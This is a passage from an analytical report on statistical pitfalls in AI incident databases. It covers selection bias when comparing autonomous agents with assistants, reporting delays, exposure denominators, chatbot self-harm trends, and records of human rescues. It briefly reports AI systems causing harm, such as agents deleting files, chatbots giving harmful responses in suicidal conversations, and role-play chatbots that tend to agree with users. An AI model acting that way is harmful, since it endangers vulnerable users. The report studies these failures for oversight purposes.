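The conclusion is plausible because a fully autonomous agent acts without anyone approving each step, whereas an assistant works on a user's request. One example of such an agent in AIR is Remoteli, a bot that chose and published posts in a continuous loop. Srivastava and Sah treat the probability that a failure causes harm as the probability that the faulty output takes effect, and people have fewer chances to prevent this when more of the process is automated. But Srivastava and Sah haven't tested this against data.

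The claim to test is that, among failures of generative agents from 2022 to early September 2026, the share that harmed a real party was higher for fully autonomous agents than for assistants. Both sets of records come from AIR's primary population. We can start by counting every record as a failure, including vulnerabilities that researchers demonstrated.

### How selective recording changes an odds ratio

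The odds of harm are the number of harmful failures divided by the number of harmless ones.

| | Realized harm | No realized harm | Odds of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | 32 | 27 | 1.19 |
| Assistant | 7 | 76 | 0.092 |

Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 12.9. To see how missing cases affect it, suppose that autonomous agents really had *a* harmful and *b* harmless failures, and assistants had *c* and *d*. The true odds ratio is *ad*/*bc*. If these four kinds of failure have recording probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂, *q*₃ and *q*₄, the record holds *aq*₁, *bq*₂, *cq*₃ and *dq*₄ of them, so:

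observed odds ratio = (*aq*₁ × *dq*₄) / (*bq*₂ × *cq*₃) = true odds ratio × (*q*₁*q*₄ / *q*₂*q*₃)

The last factor is the *cross-ratio* of the recording probabilities. *The Directions of Selection Bias* (Jiang and Ding, 2016) proves this result, which epidemiologists have long known. The cross-ratio equals the selection ratio for autonomous agents, *q*₁/*q*₂, divided by the selection ratio for assistants, *q*₃/*q*₄, so the odds ratio is wrong only if the two selection ratios differ.

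Suppose that a harmful failure is 10 times as likely as a harmless one to enter AIR, whichever kind of system fails. If we multiply the harmless records by 10 to correct for this, the share of failures that cause harm falls to 11% (32/302) for autonomous agents and 1% (7/767) for assistants. The odds ratio is still 12.9, but the gap between the shares shrinks from 46 percentage points to 10. Someone deciding how much to spend on supervising autonomous agents needs the shares as well as the odds ratio.

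If we can suggest a range for the cross-ratio, we can divide the observed odds ratio and its sampling interval by each value in the range.

| Cross-ratio | Corrected odds ratio | 95% sampling interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 39 | 15 to 98 |
| 1 | 12.9 | 5.1 to 33 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 1.7 to 11 |
| 5.1 | 2.5 | 1.0 to 6.4 |
| 12.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 to 2.5 |

Selection alone would explain the whole difference if the cross-ratio were 12.9. The six filters would together produce that ratio if each favoured harmful failures only about 1.5 times as strongly for autonomous agents as for assistants. The sampling intervals treat the records as independent, so they are probably too narrow.

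We can also express the tipping point as a number of missing events. If the only events missing from AIR were harmless failures of autonomous agents, it would take 321 of them to erase the gap, because 32 out of 380 is 8%, the same as for assistants.

Selection could also hide part of a real difference. Jiang and Ding show that the observed odds ratio is too low if harm and autonomy each make an event more likely to enter the record and having both adds no attention beyond their separate effects. Suppose journalists cover 80% of harmful failures involving autonomous agents and 60% of those involving assistants. They cover few harmless failures, but they find autonomous agents more newsworthy, so they cover 6% of those involving agents and 1.5% of those involving assistants. The cross-ratio is then (80/6) / (60/1.5), or 1/3, so the true odds ratio would be three times the observed one, or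 about 39.

If we assume nothing about how failures are recorded, we can only calculate worst-case bounds for each group. If half of the failures in each group were missing, the harmful share would be between 27% and 77% for autonomous agents and between 4% and 54% for assistants. These ranges overlap, so either share could be higher. We could be sure that autonomous agents had the higher share only if less than about 31% of failures were missing from each group.

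An assumption that links the two groups can narrow the range for the gap, but only if we apply it to both at once. Suppose both groups have the same selection ratio, between 1 and 10. If we bound each group separately, the harmful share is 11% to 54% for autonomous agents and 1% to 8% for assistants, and subtracting opposite ends gives a gap of 2 to 53 points. But those extremes would require a selection ratio of 10 for one group and 1 for the other. Calculating the gap at each shared ratio instead gives a range of 10 to 46 points. *The Missing Corner* (Qi and Xiong, 2026) studies a similar problem with estimates of treatment effects from several data sources, and shows that subtracting separate bounds gives limits that are valid but can be wider than necessary.

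### Most of the harmless records are demonstrations

So far we have treated every record without harm as a failure that happened to hurt nobody. This table from Kumar and colleagues shows how many records in each disclosure class involved realized harm.

| Disclosure class | Fully autonomous | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 17 of 17 | 2 of 3 |
| Safety failure | 13 of 16 | 4 of 4 |
| Responsible disclosure | 1 of 20 | 1 of 57 |
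| Research demonstration | 1 of 6 | 0 of 19 |

Of the 76 harmless records for assistants, 75 are responsible disclosures or research demonstrations. None of the 76 is classed as a safety failure, meaning a failure without an attacker. For autonomous agents, 24 of the 27 harmless records are disclosures or demonstrations. Such records provide little evidence about failures in ordinary use.

Realized harm appears in 54% of the records for autonomous agents and 8% of those for assistants, and the mix of disclosure classes explains most of this gap. Disclosures and demonstrations rarely involve realized harm, and they make up 92% of the records for assistants but only 44% of those for autonomous agents. One reason may be that researchers can easily test a popular assistant themselves. If they published 60 fewer findings without realized harm about assistants, the share for assistants would rise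 from 8% to 30%.

We can compare failures in ordinary use by limiting the comparison to safety failures. Harm occurred in 13 of 16 cases (81%) for autonomous agents and in all four cases for assistants. This reverses the original comparison, but there are far too few records to conclude that assistants' failures are more likely to cause harm. One more recorded near miss for assistants would lower their figure to four out of five, or 80%. If we picked three of the 20 safety failures at random to be the harmless ones, all three would involve autonomous agents 49% of the time.

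Weighting near misses by a selection ratio of 10 wouldn't correct the comparison, because it would lower the harmful share from 81% to 30% for autonomous agents but leave it at 100% for assistants, which have no recorded near misses.

The autonomy labels may also depend partly on what happened, because coders judge autonomy by how independently the system acted in the event. Suppose an agent usually asks for confirmation before deleting files. If the user refuses a dangerous deletion, the event may be coded as a near miss for a copilot that requires approval. If the confirmation step fails and the agent deletes the files, the same product may be coded as a more autonomous system that caused harm. Some of the association between autonomy and harm could therefore come from the coding rule.

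### Standardizing by disclosure class

*Standardization* estimates what each group's harmful share would be if both groups had the same mix of disclosure classes. We calculate each group's harmful share within each class, then average those shares using the same weights for both groups. The weights in the table are the proportions of each class in the full AIR catalogue.

| Disclosure class | Weight | Harmful share, fully autonomous | Harmful share, assistant |
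|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 22.6% | 100% | 67% |
| Safety failure | 18.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Responsible disclosure | 40.9% | 5% | 2% |
| Research demonstration | 17.7% | 17% | 0% |
| Weighted average | | 43% | 35% |

The gap falls from 46 percentage points to 8. Kumar and colleagues did a similar calculation for every system in the catalogue, including robotaxis.

| Autonomy level | Recorded share, primary population | Standardized share, full catalogue |
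|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 8% | 42% |
| Approval-gated copilot | 8% | 41% |
| Semi-autonomous | 24% | 34% |
| Fully autonomous | 54% | 45% |

The recorded shares rise with autonomy, but the standardized ones show no steady increase. The standardized shares don't estimate how often failures cause harm, because the weights depend on what people disclose. Weighted by the primary population's mix, the shares would be 32% for fully autonomous agents and 23% for assistants.

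Standardization also gives a few records a lot of influence. The three in-the-wild records for assistants carry 22.6% of the weight in the assistants' average, so relabelling one of them would move that average by 7.5 points, almost the whole remaining gap. For approval-gated copilots in the primary population, the same weights give a share of 41% that comes entirely from two records, one in the wild and one safety failure. Kumar and colleagues warn that such small groups don't support a precise adjustment. We therefore can't conclude that autonomy makes no difference.

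Even with more records, standardization could remove part of a real effect. Suppose flaws in autonomous agents often cause accidents before researchers find them, while researchers usually find flaws in assistants before they cause accidents. Autonomy would then affect which disclosure class a record falls into, and holding the class fixed would hide some of the extra harm. Kumar and colleagues also say that comparing records within a class isn't a causal adjustment.

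### What an E-value for selection bias adds

An *E-value* is the minimum strength a hidden factor would need to explain away an association. Epidemiologists first used E-values for factors that affect both the exposure and the outcome. *Bounding Bias Due to Selection* (Smith and VanderWeele, 2018) developed a similar measure for factors linked to both the outcome and entry into the data. Publicity could be such a factor for AIR, because harmful failures attract more publicity and publicized events are more likely to reach the curators.

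Their method uses the risk ratio, which is 54%/8%, or 6.4 before rounding, for AIR. It describes the hidden factor with an outcome strength and a selection strength for each group. The outcome strength, *x*, is how many times more common harm is at one level of the factor than at another. The selection strength, *y*, is how strongly the factor is associated with being in the record or missing from it. Selection can inflate the risk ratio by no more than the product of the two groups' values of:

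*xy* / (*x* + *y* − 1)

If all four strengths were 3, each group would contribute 9/5, or 1.8, and the product would be 3.24. Dividing 6.4 by 3.24 shows that the true risk ratio would still be at least 2. To bring an observed risk ratio *R* down to 1, four equal strengths would each need to be at least:

√*R* + √(*R* − √*R*)

For AIR, this is about 4.5. Repeating the calculation with the lower end of the 95% sampling interval, a risk ratio of about 3.0, gives 2.9, the strength needed for the interval to include no difference.

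Smith and VanderWeele applied the method to a Brazilian study of Zika infection in pregnancy and microcephaly, a birth defect in which the baby's head is unusually small. The study left out pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or abortion. It reported an odds ratio of 73.1, which Smith and VanderWeele treated as an approximate risk ratio. All four strengths would have to be at least 16.6 for selection to explain the result. They thought this very unlikely because risk ratios that large are rare in epidemiology, especially for differences in behaviour.

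That argument doesn't carry over to AI failures, because publicity could easily be more than 4.5 times as common for harmful failures as for harmless ones. The selection strengths also don't each need to reach 4.5. If the hidden factor were almost perfectly associated with harm, strengths of about 2.5 in both groups would be enough.

The method also requires that harmful and harmless failures be equally likely to be recorded when they have the same autonomy and the same value of the hidden factor. The hidden factor therefore has to include everything that makes harmful failures more likely to be recorded. Access to a live database wouldn't be enough. It may make both harm and publicity more likely, but people would still report harmful failures more often than harmless ones among agents with that access.

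An E-value therefore shows how much selection would be needed to explain a result, but not how much there was. Even a large E-value wouldn't rule out other errors. For example, companies might give autonomous agents riskier work, or coders might mislabel harm. *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds* (2020) extends the method to selection, confounding and misclassification together. Zetterstrom and Waernbaum (2023), in *SelectionBias*, describe a software package that computes Smith and VanderWeele's bound, a tighter version of it, and a bound that uses only the observed data. None of these methods would make AIR's demonstrations count as near misses.

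### Police records as a precedent

Police records pose a similar problem because they usually cover only the people officers stop. In *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) reanalysed about 5 million stops in New York City between 2003 and 2013. Fryer had earlier compared how often officers used force against stopped people of different races.

If officers stop white people only for serious matters but stop Black and Hispanic people for minor ones too, the records lack minor encounters with white people, in which force would be rare. This makes the recorded rate of force against white people too high and hides some of the discrimination. In AIR, missing records may instead exaggerate the difference between autonomous agents and other systems. If harmless failures of autonomous agents are especially likely to be missing, the recorded harmful share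 for those agents is too high.

Knox and colleagues use ρ for the share of recorded stops of minority civilians that wouldn't have happened if the person had been white. With no stop, they assume, there would have been no force. Suppose officers used force in 24% of minority stops and 22% of white stops, and ρ is 32%. Of every 100 minority stops, 32 would not have happened to white people. Force at the white rate in the other 68 gives about 15 uses of force, compared with the actual 24. Race would then account for nine uses of force per 100 stops, although the recorded rates differ by only two points. In general:

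effect of race among recorded minority stops = recorded difference + ρ × white rate of force

The police records contain almost no information about ρ, so Knox and colleagues took plausible values from outside research. For Black civilians, one earlier study implied a ρ of 32% and another, using a different method, implied at least 34%. They estimated that 39% of the uses of force against Black and Hispanic people would not have happened if those people had been white, compared with 10% without this correction.

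Their method gives a range for the effect of race across all recorded stops, including those of white people. For example, the uncorrected estimate was that race led officers to push Hispanic people against a wall in 2.4 extra encounters per 1,000, which was not statistically significant. The corrected estimate was at least 22, according to the paper's *Erratum* (2020). A later *Corrigendum* (2026) explains that a coding error had set ρ to 0.35 instead of 0.32 in one set of estimates for Black civilians. Fixing it changed the numbers slightly but not the conclusions.

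Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020) argue in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* that an average effect among people already stopped is hard to interpret, and they recommend a causal risk ratio instead. Their reanalysis also suggests that ignoring selection into the stop records may severely understate the racial disparity.

Knox and colleagues' correction also assumes that, within similar patrol conditions, chance determines whether an officer encounters a white or a minority civilian. This assumption could fail if, for example, officers who readily use force choose to patrol blocks with more minority residents. In *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions*, Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix (2026) first correct for discrimination in stops, then relax this assumption. They still find a substantial disparity in force, but small departures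 from chance encounters could explain it without discrimination in the use of force itself. Census data suggest that most patrol areas are varied enough for departures of this size, but don't show that they occurred.

A comparison of AI agents needs the same two checks. We would need to correct for failures that never entered the record, and then ask whether autonomous agents did riskier work. The correction would be harder than it was for the police data. Knox and colleagues could assume that no force was used in encounters that didn't lead to a stop, but an AI failure missing from AIR may have harmed someone. They also had outside estimates of ρ, whereas nobody seems to have published selection ratios for agents at different levels of autonomy.

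Knox and colleagues propose using traffic cameras to count drivers who pass the police without being stopped. Under their other assumptions, the total numbers of encounters with white and minority civilians would be enough to estimate the average effect of race across all encounters. Counts of all AI agent failures at each level of autonomy would help in the same way, but they would have to include failures that someone caught and corrected.

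## Test a claim about a trend

The AI Incident Database (AIID) recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The yearly count stayed under 100 until 2022. A reader could easily conclude from this rise that AI is becoming more dangerous.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase. If the incidents are independent, the 95% sampling interval for the ratio between the two years is 1.3 to 1.8. But this only shows that more incidents entered the database, which could have happened for several reasons.

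### Three reasons a count can rise

We can write the number of recorded incidents as a product of three factors:

recorded count = exposure × harm per exposure × recording probability

Harm per exposure is the average number of harmful events per use, run or mile. AIID's count grew by a factor of 362/233, or 1.55, so any three changes whose product is 1.55 would explain the increase.

| What might have changed from 2024 to 2025 | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Recording probability |
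|---|---|---|---|
| People used AI more | × 1.55 | × 1 | × 1 |
| AI did more harm per use | × 1 | × 1.55 | × 1 |
| More of the harm reached the database | × 1 | × 1 | × 1.55 |
| Use tripled and AI became safer | × 3 | × 0.52 | × 1 |
| Use doubled, AI did more harm per use, and less of the harm reached the database | × 2 | × 1.55 | × 0.5 |

AI became more harmful per use in only two of these five cases. Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that nobody can tell such explanations apart without a measure of exposure.

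### How researchers estimated the trend for chatbots and self-harm

The study of chatbots and self-harm by Mengesha and colleagues separates exposure from harm. Matching entries in AIID rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Over the same period, a language model's count of harmful conversations rose from two to at least 10,014, almost entirely because two of the 2025 entries each covered many conversations.

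The researchers then made a much larger estimate from data on use:

1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. The researchers filled in the other months by assuming steady growth.
2. About 18% of these users were in the US, and ChatGPT received roughly 60% to 75% of web traffic to the main chatbots. Scaling up to all chatbots gave 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
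3. About 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Applied to all chatbots, this gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
4. The researchers estimated that ChatGPT gave an undesired response in 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Applied month by month to all chatbots, these shares gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

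Harm therefore rose 1.7-fold while exposure tripled, so harm per conversation fell to about 0.56 times its earlier level. Mengesha and colleagues call this combination of rising exposure and falling harm per exposure "mitigating".

These estimates also suggest that the recording probability increased. AIID entries rose sixfold, from two to 12, while harmful conversations rose only 1.7-fold, so the number of entries per million harmful conversations rose from about 0.8 to 3. Lawsuits and news coverage might explain this, although chance could easily have a large effect on such small numbers.

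The yearly totals don't show that the trend reversed within 2025. For January 2024, multiplying 34 million users by 0.15% and by a 60% undesired share gives about 31,000 users a week who received a harmful response. The same calculation gives roughly 150,000 a week in July 2025, but only 29,000 in December. Weekly harm had therefore returned to about its January 2024 level, even though the total for 2025 was much higher than for 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses reversals within a period.

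### The assumptions behind the chatbot estimate

The estimate depends most on extending OpenAI's figures to other companies. It assumes that people seek this kind of support equally often from every chatbot, and that every chatbot gave undesired responses as often as ChatGPT and improved at the same time. Google had not published comparable figures for Gemini by May 2026. Platforms where chatbots play characters may be more dangerous, because they are popular with teenagers and their chatbots tend to agree with users. As ChatGPT's share of users fell from around 80% to 60%, any error in extending its figures affected more of the total.

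The undesired shares are also doubtful because they come from tests on conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to cause mistakes. The company warns that error rates in these tests don't represent ordinary use, so the figures of 2.4 million and 4 million harmful conversations are probably too high. The trend could still be right if errors in ordinary use fell in the same proportion as errors in the tests.

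Some evidence from late 2025 supports this. OpenAI estimated that its October update and other safeguards cut undesired responses in real conversations by 65%, close to the 60% cut implied by going from 20% to 8%. The evidence for the change from GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, is weaker. In a sample of 630, mental-health experts found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, whereas going from 60% to 8% implies 87% fewer. If the share had instead fallen by 52% in August 2025 and stayed at that level, harm per conversation would have fallen to about 0.7 of its 2024 level. The researchers also had no data on models before GPT-4o, so the figure for early 2024 is partly a guess.

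The 0.15% figure matters less for this trend. OpenAI says the figure may change materially as its methods improve, but an error that applied equally to every month would raise or lower harm and exposure together, leaving harm per conversation unchanged.

### Two ways to treat the uncertainty

Mengesha and colleagues judged that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. Harm in 2024, for example, could be anywhere from 1.2 million to 4.8 million conversations. They then ran a simulation that drew the four numbers independently at random and classified each result. The weights were 58.6% for "mitigating", 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating", which means that harm per conversation and exposure both rose.

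With these inputs, harm per conversation falls by more than about 5% in roughly 82% of draws and rises by more than 5% in about 14%. The researchers reduce the total weight of the classified outcomes when the draws disagree about direction, so here the total is the difference between 82% and 14%, a little under 70%. Dividing that total in the ratio 82 to 14 gives about 59% for "mitigating", so the 58.6% isn't the probability that harm per conversation fell.

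We can instead calculate identification bounds by putting all four numbers at the ends of their ranges. In the least favourable case, 1.2 million of 6 million conversations (20%) were harmful in 2024 and all 8 million were harmful in 2025, so harm per conversation would have risen fivefold. With each number at the other end of its range, it would have fallen to 6% of its 2024 level. We therefore can't tell whether harm per conversation rose or fell. The bounds would rule out an increase only if all four estimates were accurate to within about 16%.

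The lower limit of 0.06 is impossible, because it requires 4.8 million harmful conversations out of 2.7 million in 2024. Capping the harmful share at 100% raises the limit to 0.11. The simulation has a similar flaw, since about a tenth of its draws have more harmful conversations than relevant ones in 2024.

The bounds are much wider than the simulated range because they allow all four errors to be extreme at once. That would rarely happen if the errors were independent, but they aren't. Harm is calculated as exposure multiplied by the undesired share, so an overestimate of users would inflate harm and exposure by the same proportion and cancel out of harm per conversation. Both methods therefore exaggerate the uncertainty that comes from the user estimate.

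A better test is to calculate how much worse other chatbots would have to be to reverse the trend. Suppose ChatGPT handled 65% of relevant conversations in both years, the harmful share of its conversations fell from 60% to 33%, and the other chatbots' harmful share started at 30%. The other chatbots would have to reach 80% in 2025 to cancel ChatGPT's improvement. That seems unlikely, so harm per conversation probably fell if OpenAI's test results are a fair guide to real use. That is a big assumption, and widening the ranges in a simulation doesn't test it.

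Even good records of harm may not establish a trend without good records of exposure. Companies' mandatory reports of US driverless-car crashes nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues estimate that mileage more than tripled, from 57 million to 187 million. By those estimates, crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5, and the simulation gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%. But they had to piece the mileage together from industry estimates and Waymo's announcements, and they thought each year's figure could be wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the mileage was that much too low for 2024 and too high for 2025, crashes per mile rose by about 30%, even assuming the crash counts were exact.

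### When reporting biases cancel

A low recording probability doesn't distort a trend if it stays the same. Dividing one year's count by another's gives:

recorded trend = true trend × (later recording probability / earlier recording probability)

If 1% of harmful events enter the record in both years, the last factor is 1. Mengesha and colleagues therefore argue that trends are more reliable than totals when researchers measure both years in the same way. For example, the FBI received about 42,000 complaints of one type of cryptocurrency scam in 2024 and 62,000 in 2025. If one victim in 20 complained in both years, the real numbers are 20 times higher, but the increase is still about 1.5-fold.

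The biases don't cancel if the recording probability changes, which can happen at any of the six filters between an event and the record. A lawsuit can make journalists look for similar cases, and a new law can require companies to report them. The total harm behind AIID's records could have stayed flat from 2024 to 2025 only if the recording probability rose by 55%. A threefold rise in the number of articles about each event could increase it by more than that, if few events had much coverage to begin with.

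A trend can also be wrong when every recording probability stays the same but the mix of events changes. Suppose an AI agent fails 1,000 times a year, and 20% of its harmful failures and 0.2% of its near misses enter the record. In the first year, 200 failures cause harm and 800 are near misses, so the record gains about 42 entries. The company then improves its oversight, and only 100 failures cause harm the next year, so the record gains about 22. Harm has halved but the agent fails as often as before, so a reader who treats the entries as a sample of all failures would wrongly conclude that failures had almost halved.

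*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked whether AIID follows real changes in driverless-car collisions. California requires companies testing these cars to report collisions within ten days. From January 2019 to February 2025, AIID gained no more than four driverless-car incidents in any month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reports didn't produce a statistically significant correlation.

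This result is a reason not to use AIID to track short-term changes, but the test is harsh. Counts between zero and four vary a lot by chance, and AIID's incidents include Teslas under human supervision, which the state's records of driverless testing don't cover. A poor match in monthly counts also doesn't show that the trend over several years is wrong.

Abraham and colleagues also tried to correct for publicity. Deepfake incidents in AIID stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. After the researchers adjusted for Google searches for "deepfake" and for the popularity of deepfake software on GitHub, the main increase appeared in March 2022 instead. But real harm also makes people search for deepfakes, so adjusting for searches may remove part of the increase the researchers want to measure.

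### Why recent months look safer

Events take time to reach a record, so the latest months are always less complete than earlier ones. The table uses invented delays to show this effect when 40 incidents from each month eventually enter a record.

| Months since the incidents | Share recorded so far | Entries today |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 90% | 36 |
| 6 | 80% | 32 |
| 3 | 70% | 28 |
| 1 | 50% | 20 |

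The count seems to fall by 44% over 11 months, though the number of events per month hasn't changed. Epidemiologists correct for this by *nowcasting*, which divides each month's count by the share of events usually recorded after that much time. Here, 20 entries divided by 50% gives 40 again. The correction assumes that delays stay the same, and it adds only events that will eventually enter the record, so it can't account for near misses that nobody ever reports.

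Delays vary greatly between types of incident. For driverless cars in AIID, Abraham and colleagues found a mean delay of 170 days. For deepfakes since 2021, the median was one day. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a few very late reports can raise a mean a lot. Even so, one correction clearly wouldn't suit both types. The tool that Mengesha and colleagues use to search AIID can leave three months between the end of a period and the search, which is probably long enough for most deepfakes but too short for many driverless-car incidents.

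Some delays are much longer. The Kansas police lieutenant's arrest in October 2022 was among AIID's newest entries in September 2026. According to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), AIID's numbers for past years keep changing. If Stanford's researchers counted both years in early 2026, incidents from 2024 had an extra year to enter the database, and the rise from 233 to 362 understates the increase. A fairer comparison would use the 2024 count as it stood in early 2025.

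Late disclosure can also distort the share of recorded failures that caused harm. Suppose the record will eventually contain 30 harmful failures and ten near misses from one month, a harmful share of 75%. If 70% of the harmful failures but only 20% of the near misses appear within three months, it will contain 21 harmful failures and two near misses at that point, a harmful share of 91%. Near misses may well take longer to appear, since nobody has an injury to explain or a claim to file. Delayed disclosure alone could therefore explain a recent rise in the harmful share.

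### An insurance index with opposing biases

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to measure incidents per use for advanced AI as a whole. Several of them work for insurers, which want a figure comparable to road deaths per mile. They combined AIID incidents, lawsuits, and disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic into an incident index. They built a usage index from the number of users, the number of messages, the amount of text models processed, and business spending. They scaled each series to equal 1 in the first year of its index, if they had data for that year.

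From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 and the usage index to 19. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%. But biases in the data push this trend in both directions.

| Source of bias | Effect on the apparent trend in incidents per use |
|---|---|
| Media attention grows along with AI use | Upward |
| Journalists lose interest as AI failures become routine | Downward |
| Companies get better at detecting misuse | Upward |
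| Newer models process more text for the same task | Downward |
| Spending understates use because prices have fallen | Upward |

Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting outweighs growing media attention in AIID. If so, AIID makes the trend look better than it is. They also argue that company disclosures make the true improvement look smaller, because companies count accounts they banned and content they removed before it did harm. This would follow if prevented harm made up a growing share of the disclosures, since a company that blocked more attacks would then look more dangerous. If the share is constant, setting each series to 1 in the first year removes the overcount.

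The trend was still downward in 44 of 45 recalculations that each left out one or two series. The exception relied entirely on company disclosures and had little data for 2023. This shows that no single source produces the decline, but a bias shared by all the sources still could. If an incident was less than a fifth as likely to appear in the data in 2025 as in 2023, incidents per use rose.

The size of the improvement also depends heavily on the choice of data. AIID incidents per dollar of business spending fell by 91% in two years, while OpenAI's moderation actions and reports per ChatGPT message fell by only 12.5% between 2024 and 2025. Trout and colleagues reasonably call their conclusion "directional but not definitive", given three yearly data points and such different measures.

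### Why some trends have no answer

Mengesha and colleagues did not classify the trend in AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, partly because nobody knows how many attacks failed. They couldn't establish the trend in harm either. In Verizon's data, breaches at financial firms with at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50 between the two periods, while breaches at financial firms of all sizes rose from 927 to 1,300.

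The fall at large firms may not be real, because different organisations contribute data to Verizon each year. Verizon also didn't know the size of the firm in 648 breaches in the first period and 892 in the second, so large firms could have had anywhere from 117 to 765 breaches in the first period and from 50 to 942 in the second. If 8% of the unknown firms in the second period were large and none were in the first, the fall would disappear. The researchers also had no data on which breaches involved AI, so they assumed that almost all sophisticated attacks did.

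The FBI's figures are weak evidence that harm from deepfake investment scams is rising, because they cover all investment fraud. Complaints of investment fraud grew from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and reported losses grew from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. The FBI first published a separate section on AI in its report for 2025, so there is no comparable count of AI-related complaints for 2024.

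Exposure is also unclear for deepfakes. Santoro notes that it could mean the number of files people generate, the number of people who see them, or the number of situations in which they could do harm. The choice can reverse the trend. The number of US adults who use the internet, about 249 million, has barely changed, so complaints per user rose about 1.5-fold. If scammers made four times as many attempts, complaints per attempt fell to about 40% of their earlier level. Complaints per user are more useful for deciding how much to spend on helping victims, but testing whether people have become better at spotting scams requires complaints per attempt.

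People want answers to such questions even when the evidence is thin. Abraham and colleagues describe an informal 2026 AIID blog post that called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline said that a study had found such fraud "on an industrial scale". Mengesha and colleagues were more cautious. They thought attempts had probably grown faster than losses, but left the trend unclassified because they couldn't reliably quantify either.

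## Bound what human rescues and blocked deployments prevented

To estimate how much harm people prevent by supervising AI systems and reviewing them before release, we need to know how many failures they caught, how many systems they blocked, and what would have happened if nobody had stepped in. Nobody can observe the last of these directly.

Public records of AI failures contain little evidence of what human rescues or blocked deployments prevented. Safeguard performance is unknown for 390 of the 487 records in the Agent Incident Registry (AIR), and Kumar and colleagues note that people seldom report controls that work. In AIR's primary population, only two records describe real use of a copilot that needs a person's approval, and both events ended in harm. If the approval step had worked, the curators would probably never have heard of either event.

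### Where to find records of rescues

One large public record of people correcting an AI system came from tests of self-driving cars. From 2014, California required companies to report each year how often a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. The last of these "disengagement reports" before the rules changed covered more than 9 million test miles, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV says the reports aren't designed for comparing companies. They left out cars in commercial service under a deployment permit.

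California replaced these reports in April 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes the new rules. Companies must report each time a test driver takes over after a system failure. They must also report hard braking during tests, driverless cars that get stuck in a traffic lane, and total miles, which measure exposure.

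But the new rules may leave some rescues unreported. The old definition covered any case in which safety required the driver to take control immediately, while the new one refers to a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably. If a working system misjudges a cyclist's path and the test driver swerves, the company might not have to report the takeover. The braking rule may not cover such rescues either, because it applies to braking in autonomous mode, not the driver's braking after a takeover.

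Coding agents leave more detailed logs. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions, found that users of Anthropic's Claude Code interrupted the agent 3.5% to 5.2% of the time, depending on how much they relied on it. Users either interrupted or objected after about half of their prompts.

Most of these interventions probably didn't prevent harm. In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 57% watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, mainly because the agent had departed from the task. Stopping an agent from adding an unwanted button corrects it but may not prevent any damage. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a study of 6,000 sessions in which 44% of agent-written code survived into the final version, but the rest wasn't necessarily dangerous.

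The number of interventions may also be a poor measure of how well people supervise. In *SWE-chat*, users objected after roughly 46% of prompts, regardless of how much of the coding they left to the agent. Yet the code gained about 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote all of it, compared with 0.15 when users shared the work.

Interruption rates also miss some human rescues. In Anthropic's 2026 data, reported by The Decoder, new users let Claude Code run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% to 9% of the agent's work steps. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If a new user refuses a dangerous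 command and an experienced user interrupts the same command, both are rescues, but only the second raises the interruption rate.

### Why a log may show a rescue as a success

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* both report that, of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. Fortune (2026) instead reports that four to eight hours is how long the agents took. The first reading seems more likely, because OpenAI defines its research intern partly by how long the tasks would take a skilled researcher.

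The log counts these tasks as successes even though staff intervened. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks and complete 70, and staff intervene in 40 of those 70. The logged success rate is 70%, but the agents completed only 30 tasks without help. They might have finished some or all of the other 40 alone, so their unaided success rate is between 30% and 70%, provided no intervention caused a failure.

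A researcher might intervene for reasons other than preventing a failure, such as to answer a question, grant access to a file or change the goal. Counting rescues would require the log to record why the researcher stepped in and what the agent was about to do.

### Where to find records of blocked deployments

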